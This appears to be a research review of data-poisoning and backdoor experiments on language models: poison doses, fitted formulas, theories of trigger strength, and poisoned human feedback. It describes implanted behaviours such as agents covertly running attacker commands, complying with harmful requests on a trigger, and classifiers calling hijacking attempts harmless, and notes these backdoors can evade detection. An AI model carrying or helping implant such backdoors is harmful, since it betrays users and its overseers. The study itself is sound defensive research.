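As of October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the result in models with more than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern continues at larger scale. The largest dataset in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, about 58 times as many.

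The experiments also don't cover small models trained on very large datasets. No model in them was trained on much more than 40 tokens per parameter, while the median for recent dense models of 1 to 10 billion parameters is 1,040. Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples, which would partly offset the dilution from their additional clean data. If so, a small model with an enormous dataset would get the dilution without the offset. The fourfold comparisons suggest that dilution is weak, but they cover only a small part of this range.

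### A slant without a trigger

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of poison on smaller models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and contained no trigger. They then gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which brand they favoured, and measured how often it assigned the higher probability to the statement favouring the promoted brand. Models trained without the passages did so 52% to 55% of the time.

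Poisoned text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of all tokens. At 0.001%, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11.2 in the largest. The share alone doesn't explain this difference, because it was the same for both models. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest one saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

Comparing models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens makes the results clearer. Graf and colleagues do not present their results this way, but multiplying each poisoned share by the dataset size gives the token counts.

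| Model | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In the first and last pairs, the shares differ tenfold but the effects are nearly the same. The middle pair fits this pattern less well, so the share or the size of the model may still matter somewhat. Above a few million poisoned tokens, the effect levels off at about 20 points whatever the share.

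I find this more surprising than the gibberish result. Clean documents don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't directly counteract the poison. Ordinary web text does discuss Boeing and Airbus, and a larger dataset contains more of that discussion, so a contributor's share of the text on that topic should shrink as the data grows. This seems to have had little effect over this range. However, the models are small, and the test measures a shift in probabilities, which is far from showing that a chatbot would recommend one brand to its users.

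Clean fine-tuning removed much of the slant, especially in the larger models. At a 0.1% share, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest.

Graf and colleagues also estimated that a comment aimed at a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data, after allowing for pages without comment sections and for the developers' filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The constant count refers to documents that a model trains on, and an attacker may have to publish far more than that.

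### A harder behaviour

Gibberish, German and brand preferences are simple to learn. Hu and colleagues tried to implant a more dangerous behavior in agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and executes it.

They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. Every model then went through all the post-training stages on clean data. They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

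Their main score counts a test prompt as a success if any of the model's 32 attempts contains the malicious command. This favors the attacker, and they chose it because a deployed agent meets many prompts and an attacker needs only one success. After all post-training, the file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The rare string succeeded on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. In single attempts, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. Models pretrained without poison never produced it.

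So a backdoor can survive a realistic post-training pipeline, which Souly and colleagues had not shown. But the experiment used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as their 250 documents contained. Its share of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million poisoned tokens, or about 500,000 documents at the roughly 200 tokens each that Hu and colleagues' figures imply.

The style of the poisoned documents also mattered. In the largest model, changing the style while keeping the share the same lowered the file-path trigger's success rate from 92.7% of prompts to 3.2%.

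The effect of model size on persistence is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, whereas Graf and colleagues found the opposite for their slant. One possible reason is that the backdoor depends on a trigger that clean fine-tuning examples never contain, whereas the slant affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes. The two teams also used different fine-tuning data and measures, so the disagreement may have other causes.

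The main runs used the same number and the same share of poisoned documents for all three models, so they can't show which of the two determines the effect. Hu and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments that varied the number of poisoned documents and made each model's dataset proportional to its size. The results for the rare string, after all post-training and with 32 attempts per prompt, were as follows.

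| Model and dataset | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also gave 0.0% in all three models, and 2,500 gave 0.0% in the two models they tested.

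The 250-document column is not quite a fair test of the constant-count claim, because these documents were much shorter than Souly and colleagues'. The closest match to their dose in tokens is 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Even that dose produced the malicious command on at most 1.4% of prompts.

The last column best tests whether the count or the share matters, because all three models saw the same number of poisoned documents while their datasets differed almost sevenfold. The middle model did far better than the other two, which neither the count nor the share alone would predict. If only the count mattered, the three success rates should be about equal, and if only the share mattered, the smallest model should have the highest, because its poison share was 0.07%, against 0.025% and 0.01% for the others. The middle model also beat its own 4.0% average from the main runs, where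 it saw ten times as much poison.

Chance is a likely explanation, because each entry in the table comes from a single training run and repeated runs can differ considerably. In the main runs, the three copies of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% with the rare string.

For this harder behaviour, 250 documents are not enough, and it is still unknown whether some larger number would work regardless of dataset size. Showing this would require finding a dose that works reliably at one dataset size, then testing the same dose at much larger sizes, with several runs at each. Hu and colleagues did not find a reliable dose for the rare string even at 0.1%. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a related behaviour more cleanly in fine-tuning. Its hidden tool-call backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, but it never took hold with fewer than 750.

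## Fine-tuning experiments: the same pattern, with different thresholds

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so researchers can easily repeat an experiment many times with different amounts of clean data. In most cases, as in pretraining, adding clean data hardly changes the number of poisoned examples an attack requires. But that number ranges from about 15 to about 1,000, depending on the model, the behaviour and the training settings. In one set of experiments, the poison worked only after the researchers added clean data.

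### A hundredfold increase in clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Each dataset contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with the trigger and compliant answers. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items, the attack success rate for any given number of poisoned examples stayed about the same.

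Every dataset contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, so poison always made up half of the data on harmful requests. Only the number of ordinary instructions grew, which lowered the poison's share of the whole dataset. The experiment therefore shows that adding data on other topics does not weaken the backdoor, but it does not show what adding many more refusals would do.

The backdoor was also hard to notice. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that carried the trigger, and its clean accuracy was 100%. Its score on a set of school science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of a model fine-tuned without any poison fell to 50%, so someone using this benchmark to look for poisoning would have had more reason to suspect the clean model. Each score comes from only 100 questions.

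The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The harmful-compliance backdoor again depended on the number of poisoned examples, though it took more of them than in Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

A second GPT-3.5 task is a better test of dilution, because the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones and the researchers did not hold the ratio between them fixed. The clean examples were English questions with English answers, and the poisoned ones were similar questions with the trigger and a German answer. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples each time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

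The range of 50 to 90 means that the number of poisoned examples needed could still increase slowly with dataset size, by up to about 1.8 times. The evidence is also weakest for 100,000 examples, where it matters most, because most of those results come from a single run.

### A required count that grows as log log n

Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results with the same automated search that they used for pretraining. For the German task on GPT-3.5 it gave

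ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is again the dataset size and β is the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the outer exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example multiplies that exponent by 0.9. As it shrinks toward zero, the success rate approaches 100%.

Solving for β gives the number of poisoned examples required for a chosen success rate:

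β = (ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/ASR)) / 0.105

The dataset size n appears only inside a logarithm of a logarithm, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly with it. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000, 35 at 10,000 and 37 at 100,000. At a trillion it would give about 45. If the attack required a fixed share of the data, going from a thousand examples to a trillion would multiply the number needed by a billion.

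The formula should not be used to predict the count itself. Its values of 32 to 37 are well below the 50 to 90 that the researchers measured. The corresponding formula for Llama is

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

One of the two formulas can never exceed 86%, although one of the Llama models reached 96%. Both formulas depend very weakly on n, which agrees with the raw results. The figure for a trillion examples only illustrates how slowly the function grows, since no run had more than about 100,000.

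### Learning rate and the order of the data

The learning rate, which developers often choose for unrelated reasons, affected the number of poisoned examples required more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 in the German task with 1,000 examples, the number required for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. A hundredfold increase in clean data changed that number less than twofold. Higher learning rates also reduced the number required for Llama.

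In most runs, the researchers scattered the poisoned examples at random among the clean ones. When they instead placed all of them at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 or more still worked but small numbers failed. With this ordering, more clean data did make the attack harder, requiring more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean ones than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the model's parameters to a region where the backdoor is harder to learn.

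The paper is inconsistent about poison placed at the start of fine-tuning, describing it in one place as effective with 20 examples and in another as mostly ineffective. It does show that such a backdoor fades, with attack success close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Poison at the end had little effect when the learning rate declined steadily over the run, because the parameters were hardly changing by then.

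Training that directly targets the behaviour weakens it much faster. Further fine-tuning two poisoned GPT-3.5 models on about 100 German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, so weakening the backdoor took roughly as many examples as implanting it.

### A harder behaviour and a higher threshold

*SilentCall* reports a sweep designed to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. The backdoor was a hidden tool call, which makes an agent run an extra, unauthorised command whenever the trigger appears. The sweep consisted of 161 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor counted as implanted if it worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts.

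The behaviour took hold in 63 runs, all with at least 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. With the smallest clean dataset, 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, so even a contributor who supplied almost half of the training set would have struggled to implant the behaviour.

The team also grouped the runs by poison share and reported no steady trend, which is a little too strong. The backdoor took hold in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15%, in 22 of 48 between 25% and 35%, in 6 of 17 between 35% and 45%, and in all four above 65%. Apart from one dip, success rises with share. We should expect this because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so most runs with a high share also had a high count of poisoned examples. The failures just below 750 poisoned examples are better evidence that the count matters more than the share, because those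 runs had a high share but a low count.

Chance also had a large effect. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, which differed only in their random seed, reached success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were nearly identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which of them had the backdoor. The threshold is therefore a range over which success becomes more likely, and four runs per setting are too few to estimate the probability at any one point. Every run made two passes over its dataset, so the runs with more clean data also had more parameter updates.

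Clean data did strongly affect how often backdoored models ran the command without the trigger. With 795 clean examples, the backdoor took hold in 11 models, and all of them also ran the command on prompts without the trigger, typically on 94% of those prompts. With 3,181 clean examples, it took hold in 23 models, and each ran the command on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. The additional clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor, but they made it harder to find by confining it almost entirely to prompts with the trigger.

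### Larger models need fewer poisoned examples

Many people who fine-tune open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The backdoor made the classifier label any prompt that began with the trigger as harmless. The clean data stayed at 546 examples, so the experiment compares models rather than dataset sizes.

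In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. The attack's average success rate was 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate was 26% with five examples, 85% with ten and 96% with 15. The larger model was slightly better at the classification task, and the poison did not noticeably reduce either model's accuracy on clean prompts.

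This result supports the suggestion from pretraining experiments that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples, but it comes from a single-author preprint that compared two models on one task.

Adapter size also mattered. With 25 poisoned examples in the smaller model, the smallest adapters reached 53% on average and two larger sizes reached 100%. A different trigger, built from common words, reached only 79% with 25 examples. Lelle attributes much of the variation between runs to which prompts the attacker poisoned. But the seed that selected those prompts also set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, so the experiment does not separate these causes.

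### When clean data creates the backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data strengthened the effect of poison. This contradicts the usual idea of dilution, which is that clean data can only weaken poison or leave it unchanged. The exact learner described earlier does behave that way, because adding clean items can never raise a contributor's local share.

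Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. This setup relies on an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait of another model from data unrelated to the trait.

After this training, the copy never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

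The extra training steps do not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Using more poisoned lists is not enough either, since 20 times as many without clean data gave at most 4%.

They also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poison share. The success rate was zero with no poison, peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned. In this experiment, a contributor who supplied all the data had no influence on ordinary questions, whereas the proportional view predicts that such a contributor would have the most.

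Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so the model can fit the data by linking German to either one. Training favours smaller changes to the parameters, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task shapes the whole example, while the name is a single word. Ordinary questions are not number tasks, so German never appears there. The clean lists contain the number task without a trace of German, so a model trained on them as well has to link German to the name instead.

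With P poisoned and C clean examples, the model shows a fraction L of the trait on ordinary prompts that contain the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + t/P + t/(b + s·C))

The variable s measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constant t measures how strongly training resists linking the trait to the trigger, and b, which is much smaller, measures how strongly it resists linking the trait to the task. The researchers chose t = 1,500 and b = 50 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%.

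As C grows, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + t/P), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. So in this model, clean data of the right kind first strengthens the backdoor and then has no further effect. The formula is only a sketch. With s = 1, it puts the best poisoned share at about one half, rather than the 30% in the experiment. It also doesn't account for the researchers' finding that further clean data weakened the backdoor once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

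The kind of clean data matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. It also disappeared in all nine settings where they removed the names from the prompts.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave outdated names for American birds, and the trait was a tendency to write like someone from the 19th century. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, the model showed the trait in at most 10% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 clean examples that used current bird names raised this to 72%. Similarly, a small image classifier misread 10% of marked digits after training on 500 poisoned digits, and 61% when 9,000 clean digits were added.

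Apart from the classifier, these results come from two small open models, nearly always fine-tuned with LoRA, and the researchers did not test pretraining. One of the models, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, so clean data is essential only for intermediate amounts of poison.

### What "near-constant" means

The table gives the approximate number of poisoned examples at which each backdoor began to work reliably. The studies used different thresholds for success, so small differences between rows mean little.

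| Study | Model | Implanted behaviour | Clean examples | Poisoned examples required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Calls a hijacking attempt harmless | 546 | 15 |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Same | 546 | 23 |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Complies with harmful requests | 1,000–100,000 | about 30 (from the fitted formula) |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 1,000–100,000 | 50–90 |
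| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, varied learning rate | Same | about 1,000 | 20–90 |
| Clarke and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Answers in German after training on number lists | 100,000 | about 500 |
| *SilentCall* | Qwen3-4B | Runs an unauthorised command | 795–3,181 | 750–1,000 |

"Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned examples needed changes little as the clean data grow, provided that the model, the behaviour and the training settings stay the same and the poison is spread through the data. The best fine-tuning evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who tested a hundredfold range of clean data sizes. The *SilentCall* sweep covers only a fourfold range, and Lelle's study doesn't vary the clean data at all.

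The lowest and highest thresholds in the table differ about fiftyfold, so the term does not mean that the same threshold applies everywhere. Changing the learning rate alone lowered one threshold from 90 to 20.

If a contractor wrote 100 of a developer's 5,000 demonstrations, those 100 would probably be enough to implant the German switch in GPT-3.5, but far too few to implant the hidden command in Qwen3-4B. If the developer then expanded the dataset to 100,000 demonstrations, the contractor's share would fall from 2% to 0.1%, but the 100 examples would probably still be enough for the German switch.

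## Why the required number barely grows with the dataset

Nobody has established why extra clean data makes so little difference to the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. One possible reason is that clean data never contains the trigger. Another is that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples, and a third is that larger models learn from fewer examples. All three could be true, but they lead to different predictions for datasets larger than anyone has tested.

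### Clean data does not contain the trigger

The simplest explanation is that ordinary text contains no examples of what should follow the trigger, so adding more of it does not counteract the poisoned documents. If that were the whole explanation, one poisoned document would be enough, as it is for an exact learner, but a language model needs far more.

A model with a single adjustable weight shows how a network could need many poisoned examples and still ignore the size of the dataset. Let θ be the strength of the model's response to the trigger, from 0 (none) to 1 (the full implanted behaviour). Each of k poisoned examples adds (1 − θ)² to the training error, which pushes θ toward 1. A fixed penalty Λθ² represents the network's resistance to change. The N clean examples do not contain the trigger, but they may contain things that activate the same weight slightly. If the average squared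 activation is σ², they add Nσ²θ². The total is

k(1 − θ)² + Λθ² + Nσ²θ²

and it is smallest when

θ = k / (k + Λ + Nσ²)

The response reaches one half when k equals Λ + Nσ². If clean text never activates the weight, σ² is zero and the required number is Λ for a dataset of any size. If clean text activates it even slightly, the required number eventually grows in proportion to N.

That growth could be too small to notice in the experiments so far. If Λ = 200 and σ² = one ten-millionth, both chosen only for illustration, and documents are 1,680 tokens long, the required number is 201 poisoned documents in a dataset of 12 billion tokens and 215 in one of 260 billion. An experimenter would reasonably call that constant. But the number rises to about 1,100 in a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's.

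Much of the evidence fits this explanation, including the runs that added clean data without changing the model. If it is correct, data that directly contradicts the backdoor should also weaken it quickly, as the German questions with English answers did in GPT-3.5.

Other results show that clean data has some effect on the backdoor. The backdoor in the Pythia models faded during further clean training, and Souly and colleagues needed more poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning when more clean data came before it. In the one-weight model, σ² is small but probably not zero.

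The brand slant that Graf and colleagues implanted also depended little on the poison's share of the data. This is harder to explain by the trigger's absence from clean data, because the slant had no trigger.

### Separate updates on poison

Poison was less efficient when it filled more of each Pythia batch. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

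The three densities tested amount to about 102, 256 and 512 poisoned sequences per batch. If only the total number of poisoned examples mattered, the densest batches would implant the backdoor in a fifth as many updates as the sparsest. The denser batches needed only slightly fewer updates, so the number of updates seems to have mattered more than the number of poisoned examples in each one.

This is plausible because examples that teach the same thing change the parameters in nearly the same way. The optimisers that developers normally use also rescale each update, so five times as much poison in a batch does not move the parameters five times as far. Each further copy in the same batch therefore adds less than the one before.

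No single number of updates is enough in all cases, though. The German switch took hold in Pythia after four updates on batches made entirely of poison, while gibberish took 100 or more scattered documents. These are different behaviours in different models, but neither four nor 100 updates can be a general minimum.

In realistic data, the hypothesis is almost impossible to tell apart from a simple count of poisoned documents. A Pythia batch holds about 2.1 million tokens, so a 260-billion-token dataset would make about 124,000 batches of that size. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered among them at random, nearly every one lands in its own batch, so the number of updates that include poisoned text is almost the same as the number of poisoned documents.

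Adding clean data puts more clean updates between the poisoned ones but doesn't reduce their number. The required count therefore stays constant only if clean updates undo little of what the model learned from the poisoned ones. So the hypothesis can explain why concentrating poisoned examples in a few batches is inefficient, but it doesn't yet explain why their effect fades slowly.

The fine-tuning experiments don't settle whether the number of updates containing poison is what counts. The GPT-3.5 runs on the German task used a batch size of 1, so every poisoned example was a separate update. Llama trained on batches of 32. Thirty poisoned examples would fall into about 20 different batches in a dataset of 1,000, and into nearly 30 in a dataset of 100,000. If the number of poisoned updates were what counted, the poison should have worked somewhat better in the larger dataset. The success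 rates were about the same, but variation between runs could easily hide the difference between 20 updates and 30.

### Larger models learn from fewer examples

The required number could also stay constant if larger models, which are usually trained on larger datasets, learn enough from each poisoned example to offset the extra clean data.

*Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a 2024 study by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues argue that their own results are consistent with this. If clean data makes poisoning even slightly harder, and the same number of poisoned documents still works on a larger model trained on a larger dataset, then the larger model must be slightly easier to poison.

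Later work mostly supports this. Lelle's larger classifier and the larger models in Hu and colleagues' main runs were easier to poison. But Hu and colleagues measured the behaviour after post-training, so their larger models may have learned it better or merely kept more of it.

However, model size can't be the main reason the required number stays nearly constant, because the number also hardly changed in the runs that added clean data without enlarging the model. Model size may still explain why the larger models in the pretraining experiment began to write gibberish after slightly fewer poisoned documents.

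### How strong a trigger has to be

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on trigger strength. It examines how conspicuous a trigger must be for an attack to succeed when only a small share of the data is poisoned.

In their model, inputs belong to two classes, each a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread, centred at μ and −μ. An attacker takes a fraction s of one class, adds a trigger to each input and gives it the label of the other class. The trigger's strength, α, is the distance it moves each input in a fixed direction. In a picture, a stronger trigger would be a more visible mark.

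They start with a classifier that can't learn new features:

f(x) = w·x + c

The sign of f(x) decides the class. Training on the poisoned data tilts the weights w along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to sα. At test time, the trigger moves an input a distance α along that direction, which shifts the output by an amount proportional to sα × α, or sα². To keep the same success rate when s falls, the attacker has to keep sα² constant, so the required strength α grows as s^(−1/2).

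They then add one quadratic neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

Here u is the direction that the neuron responds to, and β is the strength of its response. Without poison, training sets β to zero. If u points along the trigger, poison makes β grow in proportion to sα². On a triggered input, (u·x)² is about α², so the neuron shifts the output by an amount proportional to sα⁴. The attacker now has to keep sα⁴ constant, so the required trigger strength α grows only as s^(−1/4) when s shrinks. Seddik and Seddik call this feature learning, because the network has in effect built a detector for the trigger.

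The table applies their formulas for very small shares to a classifier that gets 93% of clean inputs right, with a target attack success rate of 90%. Strength is in units of the data's ordinary spread along the trigger direction. The poisoned share in each row is a twentieth of the share in the row above, as happens when the number of poisoned examples stays fixed and the clean data grows twentyfold.

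| Poisoned fraction of the class | Strength needed without feature learning | Strength needed with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.05% | 112 | 12.6 |
| 0.0025% | 501 | 26.6 |

So with 20 times more clean data, the trigger must be about 4.5 times stronger without feature learning (the square root of 20) and about 2.1 times stronger with it (the fourth root). In both cases the poison changes clean accuracy only in proportion to s², which is negligible at these shares. Feature learning doesn't raise the maximum success rate, which is about 98.5% for this classifier in both cases.

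Seddik and Seddik assumed that u points along the trigger. They checked this by training u as well, with a tenth of one class poisoned. The learned direction reached 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at a strength of 4, but only 64% at a strength of 16. Perfect alignment isn't necessary when poison is rare. They estimate that the quadratic neuron matters more than the linear weights once the overlap exceeds about s^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 3% for a poisoned share s of one in a million.

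### The image tests and the missing count

They tested the formulas on artificial data modeled on pairs of classes from three image collections: handwritten 3s and 8s, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. For each pair, they measured the average image of each class and the spread around it, then drew 10,000 training points from normal distributions with the same averages and spreads. They poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class and searched for the trigger strengths that gave success rates of 60% and 90%.

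The required strength grew roughly as s^(−1/4) with the quadratic neuron and as s^(−1/2) without it, as predicted. On the data fitted to handwritten digits, with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the success rate was 97% with the quadratic neuron and 15% without it. A neural network also needed a weaker trigger when training let its features change than when training kept them nearly fixed.

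This mostly tests the algebra, since the artificial points were built to satisfy the theory's main assumption. The results don't fully match the theory, which predicts the same clean accuracy with and without the quadratic neuron. On the data fitted to handwritten digits, the two models scored 97% and 85%. The poisoned shares were also far larger than those in the pretraining experiments.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to the constant count that Souly and colleagues observed. The result makes a small share less of a disadvantage to the attacker, but it does not derive a constant count. They calculate what training on unlimited data would produce, so their formulas contain the share of poisoned examples but not their number. If the trigger's strength α is fixed, sα⁴ stays constant only if the poisoned share s does, so the attacker needs 20 times as many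 poisoned examples in a dataset 20 times as large.

Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger at every dataset size. A larger model might represent the trigger more distinctly, and under this theory, representing it 2.1 times as distinctly would offset twentyfold dilution. But a difference between models can't explain the results of the runs in which they changed the clean data and kept the model the same.

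The one-weight model shows where the constant count disappears. With a trigger of strength α, its response to a triggered input becomes

kα² / (kα² + Λ + Nσ²)

With unlimited data, Λ becomes negligible next to Nσ². Dividing by N then leaves sα²/(sα² + σ²), which depends on the share and reproduces the s^(−1/2) rule. Seddik and Seddik assume that clean data varies in every direction, including the trigger's, so σ² is never zero. This rules out the only case in which the required number would stay constant however large the dataset grew.

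### When a stronger trigger works less well

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, published four months earlier, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) gave a theory for linear classifiers with about as many features as training examples. An attacker may be able to use any trigger strength in training but not at test time, when the trigger might be a sticker of limited size on a stop sign. Flynn and colleagues therefore fixed the test strength and varied the training strength.

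They found that the attack works best at a particular training strength and gets worse beyond it. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to classify, so a small weight on the trigger is enough to fit them. That small weight then produces only a weak response to the test trigger. For squared error, their formula for the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger is approximately

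weight = Aα / (B + Cα²)

The weight is largest when the training strength α satisfies α² = B/C. When the poison share s is small, A and C are both proportional to it, so the best α scales as s^(−1/2). Seddik and Seddik found the same exponent without feature learning.

The formula also implies that choosing the best trigger strength can't fully make up for a smaller share of poisoned examples. At that strength, the weight on the trigger is A/(2√(BC)), which is proportional to the square root of the share. With 20 times more clean data, the best training trigger is 4.5 times stronger, but the weight on the trigger is still 4.5 times smaller. The required number of poisoned examples therefore can't stay constant in linear classifiers of this kind if the test trigger stays the same.

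The two theories seem to disagree about strong triggers. In Seddik and Seddik's model, success rises with trigger strength until it reaches its upper limit, because the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. This matches a language-model backdoor more closely, since the trigger there is usually the same string in both. But it is unclear what strength means for a string, because an attacker can't gradually strengthen a word as they can a mark on a picture.

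A trigger should work best in a direction where clean data varies least, because clean data does the least to counteract the poison there. Flynn and colleagues proved this for squared error and observed it in ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two classes of photographs with 5% poison. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, though their text states the opposite. This supports the first explanation for language models, since a string that almost never appears in ordinary text is close to a direction in which clean data doesn't vary.

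### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would keep the model the same and increase the clean data far more than fourfold. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens would give it 2,000 tokens per parameter, about twice the median for recent dense models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. One such run would take about a fifth as much compute as one of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter runs.

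The table lists what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for this change and two others.

| Explanation | 100 times more clean data, same model | Same poison packed into a tenth as many batches | Larger model, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data does not contain the trigger | Same number of poisoned documents | No effect | No prediction |
| Separate updates on poison | Same number, if the backdoor fades slowly | More needed | No prediction |
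| Larger models learn from fewer examples | More needed | No prediction | Fewer needed |
| Trigger-strength theory | About 100 times as many for the same trigger | No prediction | Fewer needed if the larger model represents the trigger more distinctly |

The experiment would also need more doses than the 100, 250 and 500 documents in the original study, with several runs at each.

Further runs could add clean documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger, increasing their number in proportion to the dataset. If the required number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant only because clean data doesn't contain the trigger, that number should rise with the dataset in these runs.

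## Poisoned human feedback

A poisoned document contains the text its author wants the model to write, but a rater only marks which of two answers is better. A false rating must therefore first change the reward model, and reinforcement learning must then pass that change on to the main model's answers. Experiments suggest that the first step is easy and the second is hard. It is still unclear whether the number of false ratings matters more than their share, because almost nobody has varied the amount of honest feedback.

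### Two steps from a false rating to a changed model

Suppose that c honest comparisons rank answer A above answer B, and k false ones rank B above A. The reward model fits these labels best when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(c/k)

With 995 honest labels and 5 false ones, A leads by 5.3 points. With 750 honest and 250 false, it leads by 1.1, and the order reverses only when false labels outnumber honest ones. The poisoner needs fewer false labels when honest raters disagree. If honest raters choose A only three times in four, the order reverses once false labels exceed a third of the total. Even so, a few false labels have little effect on any kind of comparison that many people rate. A trigger removes this protection because no honest comparison contains it, so the poisoner supplies every label on the comparisons that do.

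In the second step, the usual objective is the expected reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best possible solution multiplies the starting odds of a harmful answer over a safe one by

e^((r(harmful) − r(safe)) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model would have to score that answer 9.2β higher than a harmless one to make the two equally likely. If the starting model gave harmful answers one time in ten, a difference of 2.2β would be enough.

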